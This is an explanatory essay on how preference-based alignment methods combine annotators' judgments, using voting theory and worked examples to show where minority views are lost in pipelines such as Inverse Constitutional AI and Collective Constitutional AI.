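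Outsiders can't easily check whether a personal rubric is right. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), even trained annotators agreed only moderately on how well a response suited a given user. Reward models' scores correlated with the annotators' ratings at about 0.3, roughly the same as the stronger LLM judges' scores. The paper concludes that ideally the user should judge. This would also settle disputes about what the fifth annotator wants, but it requires asking them.

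### Members who disagree with their group

Group guidance takes fewer resources than personal guidance, but someone has to define the groups, and demographic categories may predict taste poorly. In the data that Prabhakaran and colleagues examined, annotators of the same race differed from one another far more than the averages for each race did. Halpern and colleagues point out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that very fine categories leave too little data to learn from.

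Writing a list for each group also repeats the majority vote within each group. Suppose 100 people are split into a group of 20, where 12 want short answers and 8 want detail, and a group of 80, where 16 want short answers and 64 want detail.

| Guidance | Satisfied in the small group | Satisfied in the large group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list favouring detail | 8 | 64 | 72 |
| One list for each group | 12 | 64 | 76 |
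| One list for each person | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Giving each group its own list satisfies four more people overall than a single list does. But the eight members of the small group who want detail lose the detail they got under the single list, and the 16 people in the large group who want short answers still don't get them. If the developer let people switch lists, that would solve most of this problem, but it would also remove much of the reason for assigning lists by group.

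Giving a group its own list can also turn a statistical tendency into a stereotype. Several lists may fit the same labels, and Findeis and colleagues warn that malicious people could pick the one that supports a prejudice about a demographic group. Oesterling and colleagues say their group rules should not be used to predict what any individual values. Fleisig and colleagues worry about tokenism, and want models of people's opinions to help developers decide whose opinions to seek rather than replace those people.

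Fleisig and colleagues also address privacy, since detailed records could identify annotators. They found that a person's race, which social media they use, and whether they consider toxic posts a problem predicted individual ratings about as well as a full demographic profile did. Collecting only these facts reduces the risk, but they still include race. Members of a persecuted group may not be able to identify themselves safely, so a system that depends on declared identity would miss the people most at risk. Personal rubrics don't require a declared identity, but they need a record of the person's choices or writing, which may reveal just as much.

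### One output for everyone

Separate guidance works best when each person gets a separate answer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) asks whether people should be able to set the values of the AI they use in daily life, since denying them that choice risks imposing public morality on a fairly private exchange. This is a strong reason to give the fifth annotator short answers about painkillers, because doing so doesn't affect the other four.

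The case for separate guidance is weaker when private answers affect other people or shape what users believe. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small, partly because extreme personalisation could reinforce users' biases and create echo chambers. On highly contested questions, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's views.

Some decisions can't be personalised. A forum either removes a post for everybody or leaves it up, and a benchmark that ranks chatbots has to put one of them first. A company that trains a single default chatbot on feedback from several lists must combine that feedback during training, even if users can adjust the result later. Even with a perfect list for every group, the developer still has to decide how much each list counts. Jury learning at least makes that decision visible, because someone has to choose how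 many jurors come from each group.

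## The case that the rule for combining judgments must be chosen openly

Outside jury learning, methods for combining people's judgments usually use a default rule that nobody has defended, such as a majority vote on each pair. Researchers who draw on voting theory want developers to choose the rule deliberately and publish it, because reasonable rules can produce opposite verdicts from the same judgments.

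Part of their case comes from judgment aggregation, the theory of combining several people's yes-or-no judgments on logically connected questions. The theory grew out of a puzzle about courts that the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described in 1986, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces similar observations to Poisson in 1837.

### Accurate, respectful and rejected

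Suppose three annotators judge a chatbot's reply to a question about a religious custom. They all agree that a reply is acceptable if it is both accurate and respectful, and unacceptable otherwise.

| | Accurate? | Respectful? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Annotator 2 | yes | no | no |
| Annotator 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each annotator is consistent, but the majority finds the reply accurate, respectful and unacceptable, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a starker example, in which three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. Two of the three agree that the danger is serious, two that the protection would work and two that the loss is bearable. But no worker agrees with all three points, so they all vote against the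 purchase.

Distilling guidance can run into this problem because labels record verdicts, while a judge using a rubric applies criteria. The majority label for the reply is "reject", but a judge that agrees with most of these annotators on each of the two criteria would find the reply accurate and respectful, and accept it. The collective answer would change although no annotator had changed their mind. A test of reconstruction accuracy would count this as the judge's mistake, even though the judge sided with the majority on both criteria.

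Long lists of criteria make the gap more likely. If, for each of ten criteria, 90% of people think a reply meets it, and their doubts are independent, only about 35% think it meets all ten. A careless reply tends to fail several criteria at once, so in practice the doubts probably overlap and the gap should be smaller.

### Why no voting rule escapes

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any rule that takes each person's judgments on a set of propositions and returns a collective set of judgments. The propositions must include two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. In the example, these are "accurate", "respectful", "acceptable" and "not acceptable".

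The theorem places three conditions on the rule:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of judgments, as long as each person's own judgments are rational.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people swap their sets of answers, so nobody's judgments carry extra weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

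It also requires the collective judgments to be as rational as the individual ones. They must be complete (for every proposition, the group accepts either it or its denial), consistent (the group never accepts both) and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). No rule can meet all these requirements.

The proof for three people starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together mean that only the number of supporters determines whether the group accepts a proposition. "Accurate", "respectful" and "not acceptable" have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, "acceptable" follows from the first two and contradicts the third. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "acceptable", which implies "accurate", one of the propositions it did not accept.

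The argument extends to any larger odd number of people. List and Pettit add people in pairs, one who says yes to both criteria and one who says no to both, so each of the three propositions gains one supporter. With an even number of people, they arrange a tie between "acceptable" and "not acceptable".

Requiring more or fewer votes doesn't help. If one vote is enough, the group declares the reply both acceptable and not acceptable. If all three votes are needed, the group accepts nothing, so it reaches no verdict.

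List and Pettit admit that systematicity is more controversial than their other two conditions. It requires a group to treat "accurate" and "acceptable" alike, though the group may have reason to treat them differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dietrich and List later allowed different treatment, provided that the judgment on each proposition still depends only on the votes about it. They also required the group to accept whatever everyone accepts. The only rules left were dictatorships, in which one person's judgments always become the group's.

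Some rubrics are safe, however. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) shows that majority voting on each proposition stays consistent exactly when the logical links can be expressed as statements that each connect at most two propositions. "An inaccurate reply is unacceptable" and "a disrespectful reply is unacceptable" each connect two. "A reply that is accurate and respectful is acceptable" connects three, so it can produce a contradiction. A developer can therefore avoid the contradiction by listing only grounds for rejection, but that rubric never requires the judge to accept any reply.

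### Ways out, and whom each one favours

In a premise-based procedure, the group votes on each criterion and derives the verdict from the results. Here the group accepts the reply, as annotator 1 wants, even though the other two annotators, a majority, would reject it. In return, the group has reasons for its verdict. Annotators can also gain by lying under this procedure. Annotator 2, who finds the reply accurate but disrespectful, can get it rejected by calling it inaccurate.

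In a conclusion-based procedure, the group votes only on the verdict. Annotators 2 and 3 outvote annotator 1 and the reply is rejected, but the vote gives no reason, because one of them objects to the tone and the other to the facts. A majority label also gives a verdict without a reason. The discoverer, the model that proposes criteria to explain labels, then has to supply one, and most of the group will disagree with either obvious choice, since two of the three annotators think the reply is accurate and two think it is respectful.

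Logic can't determine which procedure is right. List and Pettit point out that no proposition is inherently a premise, and that "one individual's conclusion may be another's premise". An annotator, for example, might first feel that a reply is unacceptable and only then decide that it must be disrespectful.

A developer can require a supermajority and let the judge abstain when there isn't one. With $k$ propositions (counting a proposition and its denial as one), the accepted judgments are sure to be consistent if each has the support of more than $(k-1)/k$ of the people. Fewer than $1/k$ of the people then reject each judgment, so at least one person accepts them all, and that person's judgments are consistent. In the example, $k$ is 3 and every majority is exactly two thirds, so the judge abstains on everything. Abstaining favours whoever likes the default, which means annotator 1 if the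 chatbot sends every reply that the judge hasn't rejected.

The threshold soon becomes impractical. With a verdict and ten criteria, each judgment needs the support of more than ten-elevenths of the annotators, so a panel of five would have to be unanimous on every point.

A distance-based rule picks the consistent set of judgments that is closest to what people said. In *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2012), Endriss, Grandi and Porello measure closeness by the Hamming distance, the number of propositions on which two sets differ. The table shows each set as three digits for "accurate", "respectful" and "acceptable", with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

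| Collective judgments | Distance from annotator 1 (111) | From annotator 2 (100) | From annotator 3 (010) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111, accept | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 100, reject | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 010, reject | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 000, reject | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The result is a three-way tie between the annotators' own positions, so the outcome depends on the tie-breaking rule. Weighting the judgments would also break the tie. If the verdict counts twice, the two rejecting positions win with totals of 5 against 6. If each criterion counts twice, acceptance wins with 6 against 7. The rule for combining judgments is also hard to compute for large problems, as Endriss and colleagues prove, whereas the premise-based procedure is easy.

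List and Pettit also consider giving one person the final say when the group's judgments conflict, which violates the anonymity condition. A developer does something similar by leaving conflicts between criteria to an LLM judge, which resolves them without being told to.

A group can keep majority voting without risking inconsistency if it has an odd number of people who can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The person in the middle then agrees with every majority. Annotators who differ only in strictness line up like this, because a stricter annotator raises every objection that a more lenient one does. Annotators 2 and 3 don't, since each objects to something the other accepts.

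### Most people on the losing side most of the time

So far the annotators have agreed on which criteria matter. Suppose instead that five annotators vote on whether guidance for health answers should include warnings, follow-up questions and sources. The first wants only warnings, the second only follow-up questions, the third only sources, and the last two want all three. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, their votes are 100, 010, 001, 111 and 111.

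Each criterion wins by three votes to two, so the guidance includes all three. But annotators 1, 2 and 3, a majority of the five, each voted against two of the three criteria. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this possibility in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976), and voting theorists call it Anscombe's paradox.

The next table counts how many of each annotator's three votes match a given list.

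| Guidance | Annotators 1 to 5 | Total matches | Annotators who get their way on most criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three criteria | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Warnings and follow-up questions | 2, 2, 0, 2, 2 | 8 | 4 |
| No criteria | 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 6 | 3 |

Voting on each criterion separately always produces the list that matches the most votes in total, but here each of the two people who wanted everything gets a third of the matches. If annotators prefer whichever list matches more of their own votes, even an empty list would beat the full one by three to two. Dropping sources would satisfy four people on most criteria, but annotator 3 would lose every vote.

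These counts assume that every criterion matters equally to everyone, which is rarely true. In *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer let each voter weight the issues differently. They prove that even without weights, it is computationally hard to determine whether any package of decisions would beat every alternative in a majority vote.

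Anscombe's paradox requires fairly close votes. If more than half the people lose more than half the time, more than a quarter of all votes must be on the losing side. The paradox therefore can't occur when winning majorities average 75% or more. Even then, a consistent minority can lose every vote, as happens when the same fifth of annotators disagrees with the rest on every question.

Inverse Constitutional AI could have a similar problem. The algorithm scores each criterion separately against the labels, and nobody checks whether the annotators would endorse the resulting list as a whole.

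The same five rows of answers also show that a rubric can produce a discursive dilemma even if it doesn't require a reply to meet every criterion. Suppose the digits now record whether a reply meets each of three criteria, and a reply passes if it meets at least two. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 fail the reply, so it loses by three to two. But for each criterion, a majority thinks the reply meets it, so a judge that follows the majority on each one would pass the reply. Grandi calls this Ostrogorski's paradox and shows that it has the same logical structure as the discursive dilemma.

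### Making the rule a separate step

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers already combine conflicting preferences opaquely whenever they train one reward model on many people's labels. It illustrates the stakes with 23 voters who rank three options, which could be three responses to a prompt.

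| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. In pairwise comparisons, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which forms a cycle. The ranked pairs method drops the narrowest of these results, A's one-vote win over B, so B wins. All three methods are well established, and each produces a different winner.

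Conitzer and colleagues note that some standard ways of training on human feedback implicitly use the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. They worry about how it handles clones, which are options so similar that voters rank them next to each other. Suppose 52 annotators prefer a short answer and 48 a detailed one, and the developer adds a near copy of the detailed answer that everyone ranks just below the original. The short answer gets 104 points and the original detailed answer 148, so the minority's favourite wins. Chatbots often produce near copies, so the choice of which responses to show annotators can decide the result.

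The proposed remedy is to make aggregation a separate step. The developer would have several annotators rank the same responses, combine the rankings using a named rule, and then train the reward model. Alternatively, a model could predict how each member of a representative population would rate a response, and the developer would combine the predictions using the named rule.

Conitzer and colleagues also suggest treating the principles as voters that rank the responses. The executor that takes a majority vote over criteria already does this, so it also has the problem of clones. For example, if a list asks for answers to be clear and also to be easily understood, clarity gets two votes.

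Choosing a rule involves trade-offs even when everyone gives simple ratings. Suppose three annotators would honestly rate a response 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. The average is 5, but the first annotator can pull it down to 4 by reporting 0. The median stays at 6 whatever that annotator reports. Annotators can't shift the median by exaggerating, but it also doesn't reflect how strongly an honest dissenter objects.

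### A constitution from a thousand Americans

The best-known attempt to put this into practice is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a project by the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic. It recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on one another's statements on Polis, an online platform, and had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, unclear or irrelevant, leaving 275.

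The researchers openly rejected simple majority rule in favour of "group-aware consensus". A program sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, and each statement's score was the product of its levels of support in the groups:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Here $G$ is the set of groups and $P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$ is the estimated chance that a random member of group $g$ agrees with statement $s$. The lowest score among statements included in the constitution was 0.723. Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants. A statement with 95% support in that group and 70% in the smaller one has 90% support overall but scores only 0.665, so it is excluded. A statement with 88% support in both groups scores 0.774 and is included, although it has slightly less support overall.

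This gives a small group nearly a veto, but the group can't add statements on its own. If everyone in the smaller group wanted a statement and 70% of the larger group agreed, the statement would score 0.70 and still fail. The formula also protects only people who form one of the groups. Someone like the annotator who always wants short health answers would need enough like-minded voters to form a third group.

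Huang and colleagues list other choices that affected the result. They set the cut-off so that the new constitution would have 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's. They merged similar statements by hand because the training method draws principles at random, so a repeated idea would be drawn more often. Anthropic's constitution, by comparison, contains the word "harmless" six times.

They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The publicly sourced constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's and emphasized impartiality and accessibility more. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability, religion and age.

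However, the public model's answers to opinion polls were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing more often to take a side. If so, the model may have been doing what participants wanted, since people can hold strong opinions and still prefer a chatbot that keeps out of politics. The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

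They also found little polarisation over the statements. That is encouraging, but participants voted only on general principles, most of which are easy to agree with. Participants didn't judge the model's replies, so the project couldn't detect a discursive dilemma.

### Debates among simulated people

*Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) uses the language of democracy to describe how criteria are extracted. Inverse Constitutional AI asks a model to explain a label in a single pass. Democratic ICAI instead stages a debate between personas who offer competing reasons for a choice, then derives principles from the debate. On two datasets of preferences about creative writing and similar tasks, it predicted choices better on average than earlier methods, and LLM annotators preferred its constitutions.

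The debate could bring up considerations that a single explanation would miss, such as the appeal of brevity when the detailed answer won. One of the two kinds of judge is a decision tree, which at least makes the combining rule visible. But the personas are simulated, and so are the annotators who preferred the results. A persona that argues for short answers doesn't represent any particular person, and it can't report that the final list left out its view.

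Simulated dissent can also be unreliable. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), six AI agents with assigned personas debated and voted on constitutions. One of them, the Hegemon, was meant to oppose the others. It voted against 94% of provisions when one company's model played the part and against none when another company's model did. Even the near-constant opposition had no effect on the text, because a single vote can't defeat a provision under majority rule.

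Asking people for their reasons avoids some of these problems. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method that builds principles from people's stated reasons and values, and compares the resulting constitution with one from Inverse Constitutional AI. Human participants gave 102 responses about which constitution they preferred. All 70 that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new one. Another 20 favoured the one from Inverse Constitutional AI, half of them because the participants expected direct answers containing only what they had asked for. Evidently some real people want brevity, and a majority vote between the two constitutions would have gone against them.

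### If no rule is neutral

One objection is that if every rule favours someone, telling developers to choose openly doesn't tell them which rule to choose. Voting theorists largely accept this. In *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, Slavkovik (2016) explains that the impossibility results still leave too many ways to aggregate judgments, and that these can lead to different decisions.

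The theory can still narrow the choice once a developer knows why they are asking people. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates the argument that democratic input produces better results from arguments that don't depend on results. Anyone who relies on the first argument must show that the public does better than experts would, which may be hard for accuracy. A developer could reasonably let a specialist decide whether the reply about the religious custom is accurate and let everyone vote on whether it is respectful. This gives up anonymity, but for a reason that others can examine. If annotator 3 is the specialist, the reply counts as inaccurate and the judge rejects it.

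Openness has drawbacks too. Conitzer and colleagues point out that people have less opportunity to vote strategically when they don't know the rule, though they doubt that developers can count on keeping it secret. Publishing the rule also doesn't stop a developer from trying several rules first and announcing the one that gives the result they wanted. Committing to a rule before collecting the labels would prevent that.

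If developers don't state a rule for combining judgments, they leave the choice to the LLM judge, which makes it case by case. Keeping a pairwise calibrated set of reward functions only postpones the choice until a product has to give everyone the same answer.

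## At which step a minority view disappears

Before an LLM judge receives any guidance, developers may merge people's votes into majority labels. They then test criteria against the labels, remove near-duplicates and shorten the list. A minority view can disappear at any of these steps. Researchers who treat disagreement as information mostly attribute the loss to the merging of votes, which suggests keeping every vote. That is enough only if the later steps don't also remove minority views.

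To see what happens at each step, suppose one person in five always prefers the shorter answer to a health question, and the other four always prefer the more detailed one. Of 100 preference pairs, the two groups disagree about 40 because of length and agree about the other 60.

### Merging the votes, then outvoting the criterion

If one randomly chosen person labels each of the 40 contested pairs, the shorter answer wins about 8 of them. If three people vote on each pair, the shorter answer needs at least two votes, which happens with probability $3(0.2^2)(0.8) + 0.2^3 = 0.104$. With five voters, the probability falls to 0.058.

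| Voters per pair | Contested pairs the shorter answer wins | Expected number out of 40 | Net score of "prefer detail" | Net score of "prefer brevity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8.0 | +24 | −24 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 4.2 | +32 | −32 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 2.3 | +35 | −35 |

(Four voters with random tie-breaking, the arrangement Findeis and colleagues used for AlpacaEval, give the same 10.4% as three.)

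Merging five votes therefore removes about 70% of the minority's wins. It also makes the discoverer less likely to propose brevity, because brevity would then explain only two or three labels.

But the last two columns show that Inverse Constitutional AI would have dropped the preference for brevity even if the developer had kept the votes separate. It discards any criterion with a negative net score (correct votes minus incorrect votes). With single labels, "prefer detail" is right 32 times and wrong 8 times, and "prefer brevity" is the reverse. With all five votes on each pair, the counts are 160 and 40. The filter is a second majority vote, taken across pairs instead of across people. A criterion that applies to $m$ pairs and is right on a share $a$ of them has a net score of $m(2a-1)$, which is positive only if $a$ is above one half.

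In a real case, Findeis and colleagues tested the criterion "is more concise and structured" on 7,490 preferences from the PRISM dataset. It applied to 94.6% of them and matched the person's choice in 42.7% of those. Roughly 3,000 choices agreed with the criterion and 4,100 went against it, so the filter would remove it.

An outvoted view can sometimes survive if the guidance is worded more narrowly. On Chatbot Arena, people judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. If people who like short answers also tend to ask one-line questions, "prefer the shorter answer to a one-line question" could match their labels more than half the time. This can't work in the health example, because questions are assigned to labelers at random.

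In ICAI+, their refinement of the method, Clifford and colleagues first discard any criterion with an accuracy below 55% (60% in one configuration), so a brevity rule with 20% accuracy is dropped before it can be rewritten. They then rewrite some of the remaining criteria, using examples where a criterion succeeded and failed.

Liu and colleagues check each criterion only against the label of the pair it came from, as does the method in *CDRRM* (2026), which generates rubrics from contrasts between responses. No view is outvoted at this step, because a criterion about brevity can explain a label that favours the short answer. The check can still drop labels that the model can't easily explain, and these may disproportionately reflect unusual preferences. Both methods then train a rubric-writing model on the surviving criteria. In the health example, that model would learn from 32 cases favouring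 detail and 8 favouring brevity, with nothing in the prompts to tell them apart, so it would probably write rubrics that favour detail.

### Right every time, but too seldom

Now suppose that 6 of the 60 uncontested pairs concern taking medicines during pregnancy, and everyone picks the answer that states whether the medicine is safe to take then. This criterion predicts the preferred answer in all six pairs, but it still falls below Inverse Constitutional AI's default coverage threshold of 10%.

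The people who ask such questions, a small part of the affected population, lose out here even though no annotator voted against them. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because the threshold is a percentage. With 1,000 pairs, the criterion would be right on all 60 pairs it applied to, but its coverage would still be 6%.

Similarly, in PRISM, the criterion "uses more formal language" applied to 5.4% of the preferences, about 400 pairs, and matched 61.9% of them. It was more accurate than "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", which matched 57.7%, and with 400 pairs, luck is an unlikely explanation. The default threshold would still remove the formality rule and keep the length rule. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that social and cultural biases often affect small subsets of the data, and suggest looking beyond the top-ranked criteria to find them. Finding legitimate preferences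 that matter only in certain situations requires the same search.

However, there are good reasons for a threshold. When Henneking and Beger (2025) ran Inverse Constitutional AI for *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, one candidate rule was to prefer responses that engage with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. A list full of such rules would be useless for new prompts.

Clifford and colleagues set the floor at 2% or 4%, depending on the model and dataset, so the pregnancy criterion would pass. They then build a list of 30 by repeatedly adding whichever criterion most improves a majority vote over the list. A rare criterion can be added if it corrects mistakes that the others make. If the broader criteria already pick the right answer on those six pairs, or outvote the pregnancy criterion by a wide margin, adding it doesn't improve the vote.

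The limit on the list's length can also exclude a criterion that clears every threshold. A criterion that is right on 12 pairs and wrong on none has a net score of 12. Five vaguer criteria, each right on 37 pairs and wrong on 23, would score 14 and fill a list of five ahead of it.

### One criterion from each cluster

Inverse Constitutional AI groups similar candidate criteria into clusters and tests only one from each, chosen at random, against the labels, so most candidates are never tested. In the runs by Clifford and colleagues, the original method reduced 400 candidates to 100 this way. Findeis and colleagues warn that using too few clusters may leave good criteria untested.

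Suppose a cluster holds 48 versions of "gives complete information" and 12 of "warns people who should avoid the treatment". A random draw picks a warning 20% of the time. Henneking and Beger's 2025 variant instead keeps the candidate closest to the centre of the cluster. They made this change to avoid unrepresentative rules like the one about hot sauce, and it should help. But the centre lies nearest the most common wording. If all 48 versions had one embedding and all 12 had another, the centre would be closer to the larger group however similar the two were, and the warning would never be picked.

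The choice of representative hardly matters for the outvoted rule about brevity, because the later test would remove it anyway. The random draw can even hurt the majority. If rules for and against length share a cluster and the program draws the one favoring brevity, the test discards it and the list has no rule about length. The main loss from keeping the central candidate is uncommon but accurate criteria, which would have passed the test.

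Henneking and Beger also tried grouping the preference pairs before writing any criteria. Their program represents each pair by the difference between the two responses' embeddings, clusters the pairs and picks three from a cluster to explain together. This might help an outvoted view. If the program subtracts the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's, a pair won by the short answer points in roughly the opposite direction from a pair won by the long one, so the eight brevity pairs could form their own cluster. But the researchers chose the triplets to ensure a "rule majority". In their synthetic data, at least two of the three pairs in each of the top five triplets followed the same rule, so a third pair with a different rationale could be outvoted before that rationale was written down. The program would also still test the resulting criteria against all the labels, where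 brevity is in the minority.

The merging procedure in PReMISE guards better against treating opposite criteria as the same. Roy and colleagues also cluster candidates by embedding, but a language model then divides each cluster into subgroups. It may merge two criteria only if no response could score high on one and low on the other. A one-sentence answer scores high on brevity and low on detail, so those two criteria should stay separate. At most five criteria can merge at a time, which limits how many distinctions a single rewrite can blur.

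PReMISE proposes criteria whichever response won, so brevity could draw support from all 40 contested pairs, not only the 8 it won. The next filter counts how many source candidates each merged criterion has. On UltraFeedback, only 40 of the 711 merged criteria had at least ten, and the final 20 came from those 40. This step therefore keeps common considerations, even those that usually lose, and removes rare ones.

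Preference repair, an optional step in which Roy and colleagues drop weak signals, would then remove brevity because it matches only 20% of the labels. The repair raised the judges' average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. On UltraFeedback, it also reduced the number of independent directions in which the criteria varied from 15 to 11, although both lists had 20 criteria. GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback labels, so this result can't show which people's views were lost. Developers who look only at accuracy will choose the repaired list, because accuracy against the labels doesn't measure what the minority lost.

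### Choosing for variety instead of support

Xie and colleagues select criteria using a coding rate that doesn't depend on how many labels support each one. Once in the pool, a criterion that explains a single label gets the same weight as one that explains thirty. The pregnancy criterion could therefore easily be selected, since few others resemble it.

Whether brevity survives depends on how close its embedding is to that of "prefer detail". Cosine similarity measures this closeness; it is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. With one criterion already chosen and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the gain from adding another at cosine $c$ is

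$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(9-4c^2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 5$$

An unrelated criterion adds 0.29 to the coding rate, while one with a cosine of 0.9 to an existing criterion adds only 0.07. This penalty for similarity increases as the list grows. If the list already has four unrelated criteria, including detail, adding brevity with a cosine of 0.9 to detail lowers the coding rate by 0.004, so the program would leave it out. With a cosine of 0.7, brevity would raise the rate by 0.03 and could be included.

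No one seems to have measured these similarities for opposed judging criteria, but work on arguments suggests they could be high. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested how well three embedding models find arguments for or against a claim. With the best of them, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but took the wrong side. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) addresses a related weakness, "negation blindness", by testing whether models can tell a paraphrase from a negated sentence with similar wording.

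Training can reduce the problem but make another error more common. Sparacino and colleagues cut the error on held-out data from 39.7% to 2%, but on another test set their model more often retrieved arguments that took the right side but on the wrong topic (12.9%, up from 5.6%). If such a model were used to select criteria, it might distinguish brevity from detail but confuse two rules that both begin with "avoid".

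Because the coding rate ignores support, the majority view can be dropped instead of the minority one. If all embeddings have length 1, every criterion has the same rate on its own, so the formula gives no reason to pick detail first. If brevity happens to be picked early, the penalty for similarity could keep detail out, and a view held by one person in five would displace the view of the other four. Ignoring support protects rare views, but it equally protects accidental rules such as the one about hot sauce, which would do well because nothing else in the pool resembles it.

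### Sixty criteria under five headings

If both criteria survive, they are among the roughly 60 that Xie and colleagues then have a language model condense into five dimensions, which contain 20 concrete checks in the HelpSteer3 list. The instructions require each dimension to be "non-contradictory with others". The model is given the text of the criteria but has to resolve conflicts between them without a record of how many labels each one explained.

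Rewording can remove a minority view at this step. The finished list asks for "concise, non-redundant wording", but a person who wants one sentence about ibuprofen wants less information, and four paragraphs with the filler removed would still be too much. A demand for brevity can turn into a demand for tidy prose, and a developer reading the list would think the preference for brevity had survived.

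The accuracy figures suggest that concision has little independent effect in this list. On held-out pairs, the clarity dimension, which includes concise wording, applied to 97.9% of cases and was right in 65.1% of those. The dimension for comprehensive coverage applied to 97.2% and was right in 65.9%. If the two always favoured opposite responses, their accuracies would add up to about 100%, but they add up to 131%. So the two often favour the same response, and the clarity dimension can't be working mainly as a rule in favour of shorter answers.

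### What better labels would cure

Keeping every vote fixes only the loss caused by merging votes. The other losses in the example need further changes.

| What went wrong | Does keeping every vote fix it? | What would |
|---|---|---|
| Merging cut the minority's wins from 20% of contested pairs to 5.8% | Yes | Keeping the votes |
| Brevity was right 8 times and wrong 32 times | No | Scoring criteria separately for different annotators, or matching vote shares |
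| The pregnancy criterion covered 6% of pairs | No | A lower threshold, or more prompts of that kind |
| The program treated opposites as near-duplicates | No | Checking whether two criteria can conflict before dropping one |
| Annotators accepted both answers but had to pick one | No | Asking which answers are acceptable |

Saving an outvoted view takes both labels that record who cast each vote and a different selection rule. With those labels, a developer can see that "prefer brevity" predicts every choice by one annotator in five and none by the others. A rule could then keep any criterion that predicts, say, 80% of the choices made by at least a tenth of the annotators. This would keep both brevity and detail, so the developer would have to put them in separate lists or state when each applies. Inverse Constitutional AI can't apply such a rule to ordinary preference files, which don't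 record who voted.

Another option is to match vote shares, as the ensembles in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* do, which doesn't require annotators' identities. Adding a judge that prefers brevity improves the result under this objective, whereas adding a brevity criterion makes it worse under net-correct ranking. But the developer still needs the vote shares, which merging destroys.

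The case for blaming the labels is most convincing in the last row of the table. The labels record only which answer won, so no selection rule can use them to identify cases where annotators would have accepted both answers. Chua and colleagues call this loss "preference-validity compression". They don't claim that every less popular response is valid, so someone still has to decide which ones are.

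### Planting a minority and looking for it

This arithmetic describes what the selection rules should do. A direct test would be to plant a minority preference in the labels and check whether it appears in the guidance.

The existing tests come close. Findeis and colleagues planted three rules, each of which determined a third of the labels. Henneking and Beger planted five principles in equal shares by having GPT-4o rewrite harmful replies to follow one principle at a time. An LLM judge then rated how closely the extracted principles matched the planted ones, on a scale from 1 to 10. Their version of the algorithm, which groups pairs first, scored 5.4, and the original scored 5.0. An unrelated list scored 2.2, and the planted list compared with itself scored only 5.8, so the scale is crude. Each score is also an average over five principles, which could hide the complete loss of one.

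Findeis and colleagues also describe a method that Kostolansky developed in 2024, which tries to reconstruct known clusters of preferences. They doubt that focusing more on clustering would produce more representative principles.

None of the planted rules in the first two tests was a minority preference opposed by a majority. A suitable test would use pairs of answers that differ in length, with some of the labels favouring the short answer and the rest favouring the long one. The researchers would vary the share favouring the short answer from 5% to 60%, and add an uncontested rule that applies to only a few pairs. They would record whether each planted preference was among the candidates, survived the removal of duplicates, reached the final list, and changed verdicts on new pairs. They would also need runs with no planted preference about length, because a language model may propose concision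 even when nothing in the labels suggests it.

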